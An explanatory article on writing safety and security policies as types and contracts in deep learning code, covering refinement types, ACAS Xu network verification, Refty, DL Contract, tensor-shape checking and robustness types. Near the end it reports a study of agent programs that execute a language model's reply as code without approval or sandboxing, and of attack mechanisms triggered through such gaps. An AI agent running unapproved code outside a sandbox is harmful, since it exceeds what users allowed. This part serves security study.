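# Safety and security policies as types and contracts in deep learning programs

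## What it means to write a policy as a type or a contract

A type describes the values that an expression may have. A contract on a function consists of a precondition that its callers must meet and a postcondition that the function then guarantees. Programmers have long used both to catch mistakes in ordinary software. Researchers now also use them in programs that build, train and run neural networks, writing requirements such as "the car must stay on the road" or "the chatbot must admit that it is a machine" into the code so that a tool can check them.

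A policy is a safety or security requirement stated in ordinary language by a law, a standard or an engineer. A specification is a precise logical statement of what a program or a network must do. People write the specification from the policy, and no tool can confirm that the two agree. A machine can in principle check everything after that step, but tools differ in how much they check, when they check it, and what they assume without checking.

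### Types and type checkers

In many languages, the compiler includes a type checker that determines, before the program runs, whether each operation will receive values of the right kind.

```
age : int = 41
age + "years"      -- rejected: "years" is text, not a number
```

The checker rejects the second line without running anything. Leroy (2022), in *Typing and security*, traces this use of types to J. H. Morris's 1968 doctoral thesis. Morris's type system defines a set of expressions that are certain to run without error. The set is chosen so that a machine can always decide whether an expression belongs to it, so the checker also rejects some programs that would have run without error.

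A checker is sound if every program it accepts satisfies the stated condition. Robin Milner gave the classic version for ordinary types in 1978, which is that a well-typed program cannot "go wrong", for instance by calling the number 1 as a function. The standard proof, as Leroy sets it out, establishes two properties. Preservation means that each step of the computation leaves the type of the expression unchanged. Progress means that a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step. Together they ensure that a well-typed expression never gets stuck before reaching a value. Soundness matters for security because a program that goes wrong may keep running. The C and C++ standards allow anything to happen next, and Leroy lists the real dangers as running arbitrary code, producing a wrong result and revealing a secret.

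A sound type checker rules out only violations of the condition it checks. A variable of type `int` may hold zero, so a simple type checker accepts a division that fails when the program runs. Languages usually catch division by zero and reads past the end of an array by checking the values at run time and raising an error.

### Refinement types, dependent types and contracts

A refinement type moves some of those tests back to the compiler by narrowing a type with a logical condition. Jhala and Vazou (2020), in *Refinement Types*, give these two lines:

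```
type nat = int[v | 0 <= v]
val get : x:array(a) => nat[v | v < length(x)] => a
```

Here `v` stands for the value being typed. The type `nat` contains the whole numbers from zero up, and `get` takes an array `x` and an index that is at least zero and less than the array's length. A call that could read outside the array does not compile.

To enforce this, the type checker turns each use of a value into an implication, p ⇒ q, where p is what is known about the value at that point in the program and q is the condition in the type. It then sends the formula "p and not q" to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied. If no values satisfy the formula, the implication always holds. One of Jhala and Vazou's examples subtracts 1 from a positive integer y and passes the result w to a function that accepts only `nat`. The solver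 looks for integers with y > 0, w = y − 1 and w < 0 and finds none, so the checker accepts the call. If the programmer had declared y only as non-negative, y = 0 would satisfy the formula and the checker would report an error. Jhala and Vazou restrict the conditions to a simple logic in which a solver can always reach an answer, so that whether a program passes does not depend on one solver's heuristics.

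A dependent type can mention values. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, show an example from a specification for a classifier of handwritten digits:

```
type Image = Tensor Rat [28, 28]
mnist : Image -> Tensor Rat [10]
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and `Rat` is the type of rational numbers. The network takes a 28-by-28 picture and returns ten scores, one for each digit. A programmer who gives it a 32-by-32 picture gets a type error. Refinement types and dependent types overlap. The type of `get` above mentions the array `x`, so it is dependent as well as refined. In languages built on refinement types, a solver usually handles the proof, while in languages built on dependent types, the programmer often has to write part of it.

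A contract puts the same kind of information beside a function as a pair of conditions. For a routine that computes whole-number square roots, it might read:

```
requires  x >= 0
ensures   result * result <= x
```

A routine that always returns 0 also meets this contract, so the condition, though true of a correct square root, is too weak to describe one. A refinement on a function's argument is a precondition, and a refinement on its result is a postcondition. *Refinement Reflection* (2016) illustrates this with a Fibonacci function whose input and output must both be non-negative. In everyday use, types and contracts differ in when they are checked. A compiler checks a type before the program runs, for every value that could arise. Many contract libraries check conditions during the run, on the actual arguments of each call, and halt the program when one fails. A run-time check needs no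 proof and can handle conditions that a solver can't prove, but it covers only the calls that happen and finds a fault only after it has occurred.

Some systems check refinements both at compile time and at run time. In SAGE, an experimental language described in *Refinement types in Jolie* (2016), a theorem prover tries to verify each refinement at compile time. If the prover cannot decide whether a refinement holds, the compiler inserts a runtime check, and if that check fails, SAGE records the failure in a database.

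Even a check that covers every input depends on things it does not verify. Liquid Haskell, a refinement-type checker for Haskell, lets a programmer write `assume` before a function's declared type. *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025) gives the example of a library function that tests whether an item is in a set. Liquid Haskell relies on the declaration wherever the program calls the function, but never checks that the function behaves as declared. A false declaration therefore lets a faulty program pass without warning. Such declarations are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not checked. The trusted base also includes the solver, the compiler and the processor.

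### What a network's code leaves out

A neural network is a function whose behaviour comes from numbers that training has set. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and in the hidden layers replaces every negative result by zero, an operation with the name ReLU. The whole computation takes two lines (`@` is matrix multiplication):

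```
for W, b in hidden: x = relu(W @ x + b)
return W_out @ x + b_out
```

A programmer writes these lines once, and training then adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Reading the code therefore gives almost no information about what the network will do. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden nodes that compute relu(x) and relu(−x). It returns x if the output layer subtracts the second node from the first, and the absolute value of x if the output layer adds them. Only the first version meets the requirement "a negative input gives a negative output". The two versions have the same code and tensor sizes and differ only in the sign of one weight, so a type that records only sizes accepts both.

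The same thing happens at full scale in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes to map sensor readings to manoeuvres, and later explored replacing it with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of an early prototype. Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers and 300 ReLU nodes, so one short program can run any of them. One property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower, held on one network and failed on 35.

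The 35 failures led to no repairs. Engineers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Here the specification was stricter than the policy. For a different property, Katz and colleagues found an input where a network disagreed with the lookup table. They attributed this to a fault in the network and planned to retrain it. A solver produces the same kind of counterexample in both situations, so an engineer has to decide whether to change the specification or the network.

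### One policy as a formula

Property 3 in the same study requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", which means holding the present course. To make this checkable, Katz and colleagues had to define "directly ahead" and "moving towards" in terms of the network's five inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Bound in Property 3 |
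| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | distance between the two aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees either side |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own | at least 3.10 radians (π, about 3.14, is exactly opposite) |
| v_own | speed of the aircraft | at least 980 feet per second |
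| v_int | speed of the intruder | at least 960 feet per second |

The network returns five scores, one each for clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score marks the best action. "Must not advise clear of conflict" therefore becomes a comparison of scores. If f is the network and P(x) stands for the five bounds together, the specification is:

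for every input x, if P(x) then some other score in f(x) is lower than the COC score.

This has the form of a contract, with the bounds as precondition and the comparison as postcondition. Writing Q(y) for the comparison turns it into a refinement type for the network, {x | P(x)} → {y | Q(y)}. As in the `nat` example, a solver checks it by looking for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. This is hard because the formula now contains 300 ReLU nodes. Each can be active or held at zero, so a general SMT solver that tries the combinations one by one faces up to 2³⁰⁰ of them. Katz and colleagues built a network verifier, a solver specialised for this task, that avoids most of these case distinctions.

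Their verifier took 28,156 seconds, or just under eight hours, to prove Property 3 on all 42 networks they tested. They left out the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft were at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. Verifiers have become far faster since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks, and current tools settle many of the individual ACAS Xu queries in seconds.

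The bounds show how much narrower the formula is than the policy. Two aircraft that meet head-on at these speeds close at about 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet apart, they pass or collide in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, hardly alters the path. Property 3 tests the network for one gross error in a small region. It does not establish that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) combines the networks with equations for the motion of both aircraft and follows the encounter second by second. It finds the system unsafe even assuming constant speed, no sensor noise, and an aircraft that follows the advice exactly and at once.

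The proof itself also has a weakness. Exact arithmetic was too slow for millions of solver steps, so the verifier used rounded floating-point numbers with safeguards against accumulated error. Katz and colleagues say these safeguards raise confidence but do not guarantee soundness, so the solver's arithmetic is part of the trusted base.

### Local robustness

For an aircraft controller, engineers can name the situations that matter. For an image classifier they mostly cannot, since nobody has a formula over pixels for "contains a pedestrian". The usual substitute is robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro and colleagues define it around a chosen input x̂, for a network f and two small constants ε and δ:

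for every x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers. For a classifier, the conclusion is often that x and x̂ receive the same label. Katz and colleagues use this version and measure distance as the largest change in any single input. The property is "local" because x̂ is fixed. A global version covers every pair of nearby inputs, which requires two copies of the network in one formula. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove the global version only for small networks.

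Cordeiro and colleagues observe that robustness, too, is a refinement type, because it narrows the input of f to a small region around x̂ and the output to a small region around f(x̂). They add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone. The property covers every x in the region and the training set contains only a few, so somebody has to state it separately.

Choosing ε takes judgement. Katz and colleagues tried five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. The verifier found a change of advice within a distance of 0.05 of one point but none within 0.025, and it found none even within 0.1 of another. They concluded that engineers would have to set acceptable thresholds point by point. Robustness also does not imply correctness. A network that gives every picture the same label is perfectly robust, just as the routine that always returns 0 met its contract. In *Formal Specification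 for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues also object that not all misclassifications matter equally, so a robustness result means little until someone connects it to the application around the network.

### The AISEC project and the targets of a policy

A British project, AI Secure and Explainable by Construction (AISEC), made a particularly explicit proposal to use types as the common way to express such requirements. Types would "embed security and safety contracts directly into programs that implement AI", and SMT solvers and similar tools would check them. The project also planned a development environment for lawyers and security experts as well as verification specialists and engineers. Heriot-Watt University led the work with the universities of Edinburgh and Strathclyde. The investigators listed on AISEC's team page include a professor of computational legal theory,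 two researchers in conversational systems, and specialists in types and verification.

According to the University of Edinburgh's *AISEC* record, the project ran from September 2020 to December 2024 and was funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. EnnCore's *Security for all in an AI enabled society* lists it among several projects under one call on AI and cyber-security. Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*, was an academic partner, and the industrial partners included Five AI, HORIBA MIRA, Imandra, Amazon and Microsoft Research. The project's two application areas were autonomous vehicles and chatbots. A later description by the University of Southampton identifies the specification language Vehicle as the environment the project develops. Two of the investigators, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, have since taken up a project on logic for verified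 machine learning within ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, also in the UK. Komendantskaya and Katz both co-wrote the paper by Cordeiro and colleagues, so the case for robustness as a refinement type comes partly from people with a stake in the approach.

"Programs that implement AI" covers several pieces of software, and a policy can apply to any of them. Seshia and colleagues' survey sorts specifications for neural networks by the behaviour they describe, and suggests a division into three targets.

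A policy can constrain the program that builds and trains the network. For example, "The trained model must not reveal any one person's medical record" constrains the training procedure, whatever weights it produces. People wrote this program, so ordinary software verification methods apply to it. Seshia and colleagues cite work that found errors in machine-learning systems of this kind using an interactive theorem prover, a tool in which a person writes a proof and a small program checks each step.

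A policy can instead constrain the function that the trained network computes, as Property 3 and robustness do. The proof then depends on the particular weights, so it no longer applies after the network is retrained.

The last thing a policy can constrain is the code that acts on the network's output. Seshia and colleagues describe an emergency-braking system in which a network detects obstacles and a controller applies the brakes. The requirement on the whole system is short and exact. Whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any obstacle must exceed a set minimum. But they consider the detection task itself very hard, if not impossible, to specify formally. Constraining the surrounding code can therefore be more practical, although a proof that the car stops in time still needs an assumption about how often, and how badly, the network misses an obstacle.

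Working systems exist for all three targets. Tensor-shape types, library contracts and privacy types apply to the training program. Robustness types and network verifiers apply to the trained function, in image classifiers and in a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. Capability types restrict what a program may do with a language model's output, such as which files it may write. A car controller and a medical device need two of these at once, because their safety proofs combine a statement about the network with one about the physical system it controls.

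## Code that builds and trains a network: Refty and DL Contract

A programmer builds a network from operators, the ready-made operations in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Each operator accepts only tensors of certain sizes. The programmer also chooses the hyperparameters, settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of images the program processes at once. A bad combination of these choices may crash the training job, or the job may finish and produce a useless network.

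Refty (Microsoft Research, 2022) checks for such mistakes before the job starts, and DL Contract (mainly Iowa State University, 2023) checks for them while the job runs.

### Refty: refinement types for operators

Mismatched tensor shapes are a fairly common cause of bugs. *Refty* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which they caused 24 of 175 TensorFlow bugs, and another, of an internal Microsoft platform, in which they caused 57 of the 668 failures specific to deep learning.

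A small classifier of handwritten digits in the same paper shows how they arise. A 3-by-3 window slides over a 28-by-28 picture and produces 16 pictures of 26 by 26. A second operator halves each side to 13. The next layer therefore receives 16 × 13 × 13 = 2,704 numbers, and the programmer has to work out this total by hand and type it into the program. If someone later widens the window to 5 by 5, the right total becomes 2,304, but the code still contains 2,704, so the program crashes when it runs.

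Refty gives each kind of operator a refinement type that covers both the tensors and the hyperparameters. The sliding window belongs to an operator called a convolution. Its main settings are the width k of the window, the stride s, which is the number of pixels the window moves at each step, and the padding p, which is the number of extra rows and columns added on each side of the picture. For square pictures and windows, the core of the type is:

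```
Conv2d : {x | x has 4 dimensions, every size > 0}
      -> k : {k | k > 0}
      -> s : {s | 0 < s <= k}
      -> p : int
      -> {y | height(y) = floor((height(x) + 2p - k) / s) + 1,
              height(y) > 0}
```

The four dimensions are the number of pictures, the number of channels (such as red, green and blue), the height and the width. The formula for the output height counts the positions the window can take. The window has H + 2p − k pixels of room to move in steps of s, and its starting position adds one to the count.

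Suppose a programmer stacks three convolutions on a 28-by-28 picture, each with k = 5, s = 2 and p = 0.

| Layer | Input height | Calculation | Output height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 | floor(23 / 2) + 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | floor(7 / 2) + 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | floor(−1 / 2) + 1 | 0 |

A window 5 pixels wide does not fit on a picture 4 pixels wide. The third output would have height 0, which breaks the last condition in the type, so Refty rejects the network before training begins. The height is 0 because the formula rounds −0.5 down to −1. Rounding towards zero, as whole-number division does in C, would give a height of 1, and Refty would accept the faulty layer.

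### From a model to a set of constraints

Refty does not read the Python program. It takes a saved model file, from which it recovers the computation graph, a diagram of which operator feeds which. The developer also supplies a list of hyperparameters with the values each may take. Refty then visits the operators in the order in which the framework would run them. At each one it fetches a ready-made set of formulas for that kind of operator, fills in the names, and passes the result to Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver. It adds equations stating that each operator's input equals the output of the one before. Last come the permitted values. If the window in the example may be 3 or 5 pixels wide, the constraints on height are:

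```
h0 = 28
h1 = floor((h0 - k) / 2) + 1    h1 > 0
h2 = floor((h1 - k) / 2) + 1    h2 > 0
h3 = floor((h2 - k) / 2) + 1    h3 > 0
k = 3 or k = 5
```

With k = 3 the heights are 28, 13, 6 and 2, and every condition holds. With k = 5 no solution exists. Here a solution is a working configuration and a setting without one is a fault, whereas in the `nat` example a solution was a counterexample that revealed an error. For each fault, Refty can also report a smallest set of formulas that contradict one another, along with the operators they came from, which in this case would lead the developer to the third layer.

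Refty can use the Z3 solver to check combinations of settings one at a time or all together. Z3 returns only one solution per query, so in the second mode Refty adds a formula that excludes each solution it finds and repeats the query until no solutions remain. The combinations that never appeared are the faulty ones. Gao and colleagues timed both modes on Inception-V3, an image classifier, with 13,122 combinations of settings. On one processor thread, the first mode took 39 minutes and the second took 144. With 12 threads and the work split into small pieces, both took about three minutes. A trial run of a real model on one batch of data took 6 to 7 seconds, so 13,122 trial runs would take about a day.

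The tool is most useful for automated searches, which launch many configurations at once, because a mistake in the shared design can crash tens or hundreds of them. It helps less with a single configuration, since a developer can find a crash in seconds by starting the job.

### How far the perfect score goes

To test Refty, Gao and colleagues ran each configuration on one batch of data and counted it as faulty if the program crashed or failed an assertion they had added to catch silent errors. One silent error is giving PyTorch images with the channels after the height and width instead of before. Refty's results matched the runs for all 4,544 configurations of five single operators and all 3,584 configurations of five complete models, across both frameworks. More than half the configurations in each group were faulty.

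The rules therefore agree with PyTorch 1.5.1 and TensorFlow 1.13.1 on those grids of settings. Gao and colleagues chose the values to produce every category of error, rather than taking them from bugs that developers had reported. In a comparison with Pythia, an older tool that checks shapes in TensorFlow's Python code, Refty caught all 270 faulty configurations of one program and Pythia caught 33. That test contained no correct configurations, so a tool that rejected everything would also have caught all 270.

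People wrote the rules by hand for more than 70 kinds of operator, working from mathematical definitions and the frameworks' source code. Gao and colleagues name this as a threat to the validity of their results, and their paper contains two mistakes in printed rules. The type for matrix multiplication gives the result as many columns as the second matrix has rows, although the sentence beside it correctly says columns. The type for convolution requires a padding of at least 1, but the paper's digit classifier uses none. Both may be misprints that aren't in the tool, but the rules are still part of the trusted base, because a solver would enforce a wrong rule too.

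Some rules also reflect a view of good design. Refty treats a stride larger than the window as an error because the window then skips part of the picture. Such a layer runs without crashing, and some designers want it. The image classifier ResNet, for example, uses a 1-by-1 window with a stride of 2 in its shortcut connections.

### DL Contract: conditions on library calls

Many faults leave every tensor the right size. *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2023) begins with a digit classifier that runs to the end but reaches only 9.78% accuracy on its training data, about the same as guessing among ten digits. A correct version reaches about 99%. The faulty program applies ReLU in the last layer, uses a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) meant for two classes, and takes in raw pixel values from 0 to 255 without scaling them down.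 Keras, the library it uses, gives no error message for any of these mistakes.

An ordinary contract on a function can refer only to its arguments and result. This is not enough to check whether a loss function is right, because that depends on how many classes the last layer distinguishes and how that layer computes its output, both of which the programmer set in an earlier call. DL Contract therefore lets a contract refer to values it computes from the data, from the model object that the library calls share, or from the record of training. Ahmed and colleagues call these values ML variables. Examples are the activation function of the last layer, the spread of the training data, and the change in loss from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next.

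The contract against unscaled data is short. With the error message abridged, it reads:

```
@new_contract
def data_normalization(x):
    normalization_interval = np.max(x) - np.min(x)
    if normalization_interval > 2.0:
        raise ContractException("Data should be normalized")

@contract(x='data_normalization')
def fit(self, x=None, y=None, ...):
```

Here `fit` is the Keras function that trains a model and `x` is the training data. The ML variable `normalization_interval` is the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in the data, and the precondition requires it to be at most 2. For raw pixels the difference is 255, so the program stops before training and shows a message telling the user to divide the data by 255.

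The check happens in the following order:

1. When Keras loads, DL Contract stores each function marked `@new_contract` in a dictionary under its name.
2. When a program calls `fit`, DL Contract intercepts the call, reads the `@contract` line, and pairs each condition with the actual argument.
3. It runs the conditions, which may be type tests or stored functions such as the one above. The first failure raises an error and ends the program.
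4. If all of them pass, the original `fit` runs.
5. DL Contract then tests the result against any postcondition and, if that holds too, returns it to the program.

Postconditions on `fit` can use the whole training record. One of them checks for overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. It compares epochs in pairs and raises an error if the loss on held-out data rises between the two while the loss on the training data falls or stays level, so a single noisy epoch can trigger it.

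The normalisation contract is just as blunt. Practitioners commonly rescale data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The resulting values often run from about −3 to 3, a spread of 6, so the contract rejects data that most practitioners would call normalised. It would also accept data lying entirely between 1,000 and 1,001.

### What the DL Contract tests found

Ahmed and colleagues wrote 15 contracts for `fit` and for `compile`, the Keras function that sets the loss and the training method. The contracts caught 259 of 272 faulty programs (95%) from four existing collections. On 257 correct programs, they raised 18 false alarms, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute mainly to randomness in training.

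The collections behind the totals differ greatly. AUTOTRAINER supplies 203 of the faulty programs, each with at least one of the five training problems that five of the contracts specifically target. Two other collections consist of programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub, which are closer to what a user would check. On these, the contracts caught 52 of 57 faulty programs and raised 15 false alarms on 57 correct ones, about one in four, enough to make a user doubt the messages.

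Ahmed and colleagues report that the contracts add about 15% to running time, but their measurements range from 1% for jobs of about 24 minutes to about 80% for programs that finish in three seconds, which suggests a start-up delay of a few seconds. The contracts usually save time when a program is faulty. Of six faulty image classifiers that would otherwise have trained for 20 minutes or more, five stopped within half a minute and the sixth stopped after 11 minutes.

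Ahmed and colleagues also gave three faulty programs to 20 volunteers (17 doctoral students, two master's students and one postdoctoral researcher). None of them found any of the bugs with ordinary Keras, but with the contracts they found and fixed the bugs by following the messages. On a five-point scale, 90% rated the contracts 4 or 5 for finding bugs and 95% did so for fixing them. The volunteers then followed a tutorial and wrote three contracts, and 65% rated writing them as easy or very easy. Since the messages name both the fault and the remedy, the study shows that people can act on them, but it does not compare them with any other debugging tool.

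### Checking before a run and during it

| | Refty | DL Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of the check | Before the job starts | At each annotated library call |
| Evidence | Operator graph and permitted settings | Actual data, model and training record |
| Typical fault | A layer whose output has height 0 | Unscaled pixels or a loss that stops falling |
| Blind spot | Values in the data and the course of training | Settings that the run does not use |
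| Cost | Well under a second per setting, after a warm-up of up to about 3 seconds | A few seconds per run, plus any training that precedes a failed postcondition |
| Author of the conditions | Refty's developers | Developers of the library |
| Work for the user | Supply the model and the permitted settings | None beyond installing the annotated library |

The two kinds of check complement each other. No tool can determine before a run whether the loss will fall, since that depends on the data and on random starting weights. A run-time check would find the zero-height layer only if someone ran a configuration that contained it. In both systems, specialists write the conditions once and many users benefit, but a wrong condition affects all of those users.

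Both systems prevent faulty construction or faulty training, but neither establishes that the trained network behaves safely. If someone swapped the labels "pedestrian" and "road sign" throughout a data set, including the test data, the trained network would classify pedestrians as road signs. Refty would still accept the model because every tensor would keep its size. DL Contract's conditions could also hold, because the loss would fall smoothly and accuracy on the test data would be high.

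### Shape checking in 2025 and 2026

Proof-based shape checkers have not spread widely in industry. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (Suwa and Igarashi, 2026) gives some likely reasons. Hand-written proofs break when the program changes, solvers take an unpredictable amount of time, and checkers raise false alarms on code that a person can see is correct. Common tensor operations that stretch one array to fit another are also hard to describe in a type.

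One of Suwa and Igarashi's examples stacks three matrices with m, k and m rows vertically and multiplies the result by a matrix with k + 2m columns. A dependently typed language needs a proof that m + k + m equals k + 2m for all whole numbers. Suwa and Igarashi instead split the program into two stages. The first stage runs at compile time, with the actual sizes filled in. If m = 2 and k = 1, it compares 5 with 5 and generates code for matrices of those sizes. If the numbers differ, compilation stops and the error message points to the call that caused the mismatch.

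They prove that any code the first stage generates is free of shape mismatches. The guarantee covers only the sizes the code is compiled for, much as Refty's first mode checks one combination of settings at a time. Their prototype accepts 10 example programs that they translated by hand from ocaml-torch, a version of PyTorch for OCaml.

A second line of work puts shapes into the type checkers that programmers already run. Pyrefly is a type checker for Python from Meta, and Pyrefly's *Talk* at the PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit introduced experimental support for tensor shapes. According to Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes*, the feature now covers PyTorch and two other Python libraries for arrays, NumPy and JAX. The programmer annotates the inputs and outputs of functions, and Pyrefly works out the rest:

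```
features     : Tensor[[1000, 3]]
coefficients : Tensor[[3, 1]]
features @ coefficients      -- inferred: Tensor[[1000, 1]]
```

Many programmers already write such shapes in comments, but no tool checks these comments, and they go out of date when the code changes. Pyrefly shows the inferred shapes in the editor and updates them with the code.

Pyrefly's designer deliberately left out a solver. To compare two sizes, Pyrefly simplifies both expressions by a fixed list of rules and tests whether the results are identical. This keeps the comparison simple but misses some equalities. One example in Pyrefly's *Shape Types* is N × (X // N), where `//` is division rounded down. It equals X only when N divides X exactly. With X = 10 and N = 3, for instance, it equals 9. The expression is common in language models, which split a vector among several "attention heads" and then join the pieces again.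 A programmer who knows that the division is exact has to write `type: ignore`, which silences the checker on that line. When a size can't be known in advance, the programmer can write plain `Tensor`, and Pyrefly stops tracking the shape there.

For most PyTorch operators, including convolution, contributors write the shape rule in a very small subset of Python. These rules serve the same purpose as Refty's hand-written types. Pyrefly's *Contributing to Tensor Shape Support* warns that a rule that does not compile produces no error in the programs that depend on it. Pyrefly instead marks the affected shapes as unknown. In projects that have not configured a type checker, Pyrefly's default mode shows no shape errors. A Pyrefly report with no errors is therefore weaker evidence than the guarantee that Suwa and Igarashi prove. In the example with three convolutions, the outcome would depend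 on whether the convolution rule rejects a height of 0, because Pyrefly accepts 0 as a size in a written type.

Language models have also begun to reduce the work of annotation. Pyrefly's designer annotated nanoGPT, a small teaching version of GPT-2, by hand and then had an AI agent convert other open-source models. The agent grades its own result on measures such as how many shapes it covered, then decides whether to try again. Two tries are usually enough.

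### Contracts around calls to a language model

Contracts in machine learning first covered training libraries and now also cover programs that call a large language model while they run. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, places a contract around every such call. The contract specifies the required types and meaning of the input and output. When a condition fails, the layer tries to steer the model towards an answer that meets it. The model may still not comply, so Leoveanu-Condrei describes contract satisfaction as probabilistic.

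Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined how well 40 popular open-source agent programs protect their calls to language models, looking at 496 places where such calls occur. An ordinary function can be written to meet its postcondition, but a postcondition on a language model's reply holds only where the surrounding program checks it.

Code doesn't show which checks are missing, so Weng and colleagues had to determine independently which checks each call should have. One AI agent read the code and described the purpose of the call without mentioning its existing checks. A second agent, which never saw the code, used that description to derive the conditions the call should satisfy. A third listed the conditions that the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every step.

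In 82% of the places, the program checked something both before and after the call, but 63% of the expected conditions were unmet and only 5.3% of the places satisfied their whole contract. Of the conditions that concern the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, 67% were only requested of the model, and the program did nothing to enforce them. The coding agent CodeWhale is an example of a program with an inadequate check. It runs a model's reply as Python code whenever the reply contains a block marked for execution. It checks that such a block is present but not that anyone approved running it, and it provides no sandbox, although its documentation describes the feature as sandboxed.

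These percentages depend on what the second agent considered necessary, and a more lenient one would have found fewer gaps. The run-time tests are harder to dispute. Weng and colleagues tried to trigger 60 mechanisms behind the gaps that an attacker might exploit in the running programs. They triggered 38, and adding the missing condition to the code stopped all of them.

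## Robustness as a refinement type: StarChild and Lazuli

Shape types and library contracts accept whatever function training produces. In *Neural networks, secure by construction*, Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020) tried to use the function's type to specify what it must do. They wrote two libraries, StarChild for the programming language F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell. A StarChild user can declare that a network is robust, and the program compiles only if an SMT solver proves the claim for the network's weights. They concluded that the approach could make verification much easier for users, but that SMT solvers could not handle networks as large as people need.

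### From a Python script to a typed program

A year earlier, Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)*, compared ways of teaching verification to master's students in artificial intelligence. Their running example is a single node with two inputs that should compute logical AND, returning 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The node multiplies each input by a weight, adds a bias, and returns 1 if the total is at least zero.

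The easiest method for students combines Python with the solver Z3. The script trains the node in Python, gets pairs of inputs between 0.7 and 1.5 from Z3, and checks whether the node returns 1 for each pair. Z3 only supplies these test points from a finite grid and never receives the node itself. Somebody has to prove on paper that the grid is fine enough.

Komendantskaya and colleagues warned that such an indirect link between network and property would cause errors, and their example contains one. The weights they print are about 0.194 and 0.195, with a bias of −0.184. For the inputs 1 and 0, the total is 0.010, so the node returns 1 and computes OR instead of AND. The script reports no fault because it tests only pairs in which both inputs count as true, where AND and OR agree. The printed grid also stops at 0.95, although the region extends to 1.5.

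An interactive theorem prover such as Coq removes the indirect link because the user defines the network and proves the property in one language, but the user has to write much of the proof by hand. F* is a compromise, a functional programming language with refinement types whose compiler can pass parts of a proof to Z3.

### The type of a robust network

Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020), in *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, write local robustness around a chosen point x̂ as the type of a function f:

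f : (x : ℝⁿ {‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε}) → (y : ℝ {y = ŷ})

The braces hold the refinements, and ŷ is the right answer for the region around x̂. Every function of this type is robust around x̂, so checking the type and proving robustness are the same task.

The slides for the talk apply this to the AND gate. There Komendantskaya, Kienitz and Kokke (2020) count an input as "truthy" if it lies close to 1, and define a function `verify` that does nothing except run the network. In slightly simplified notation:

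```
truthy x = (1 - eps <= x) and (x <= 1 + eps)

verify : (x1 : real {truthy x1})
      -> (x2 : real {truthy x2})
      -> (y  : real {y = 1})
verify x1 x2 = run model [x1, x2]
```

The network has a plain type that records only its size, and the type of `verify` states the safety requirement. The `verify` type covers only one of the four cases of AND, so a node that always returned 1 would pass, as would the OR gate from 2019. The README of *StarChild* covers all four with assertions, which F* checks in the same way as types. The output must be 1 if both inputs are near 1, and 0 if either is near 0. Lazuli puts the conditions into the argument types. The example in Ecosyste.ms' *Lazuli*, a copy of that library's README, declares types `Truthy` and `Falsy` with a tolerance of 0.1 and uses them for the same four cases.

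### One formula for the network and the property

The gate in the StarChild README has these values:

```
model      : network 2 1 1      -- 2 inputs, 1 output, 1 layer
weights    = 228300/13 and 228300/13
bias       = -337910/13
activation = Sigmoid
eps        = 0.24
```

A function such as `run` has no side effects, so its result depends only on its arguments. F* can therefore translate the function directly into the solver's logic. As in the `nat` example, the solver then looks for a counterexample. For a first input near 0 and a second near 1, the formula amounts to:

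```
-0.24 <= x1 <= 0.24
 0.76 <= x2 <= 1.24
z = (228300*x1 + 228300*x2 - 337910) / 13
y = activation(z)
y != 0
```

Z3 finds no solution, so F* accepts the assertion. Because the weights are known numbers, the line for z never multiplies one unknown by another, and Z3 solves such linear arithmetic efficiently.

The result is easy to check by hand. The weighted sum z increases with each input, so the point in each region closest to being misclassified is a corner.

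| Case | Most dangerous inputs | z | Required output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both near 1 | 0.76 and 0.76 | about +700 | 1 |
| One near 0, one near 1 | 0.24 and 1.24 | −2.0 | 0 |
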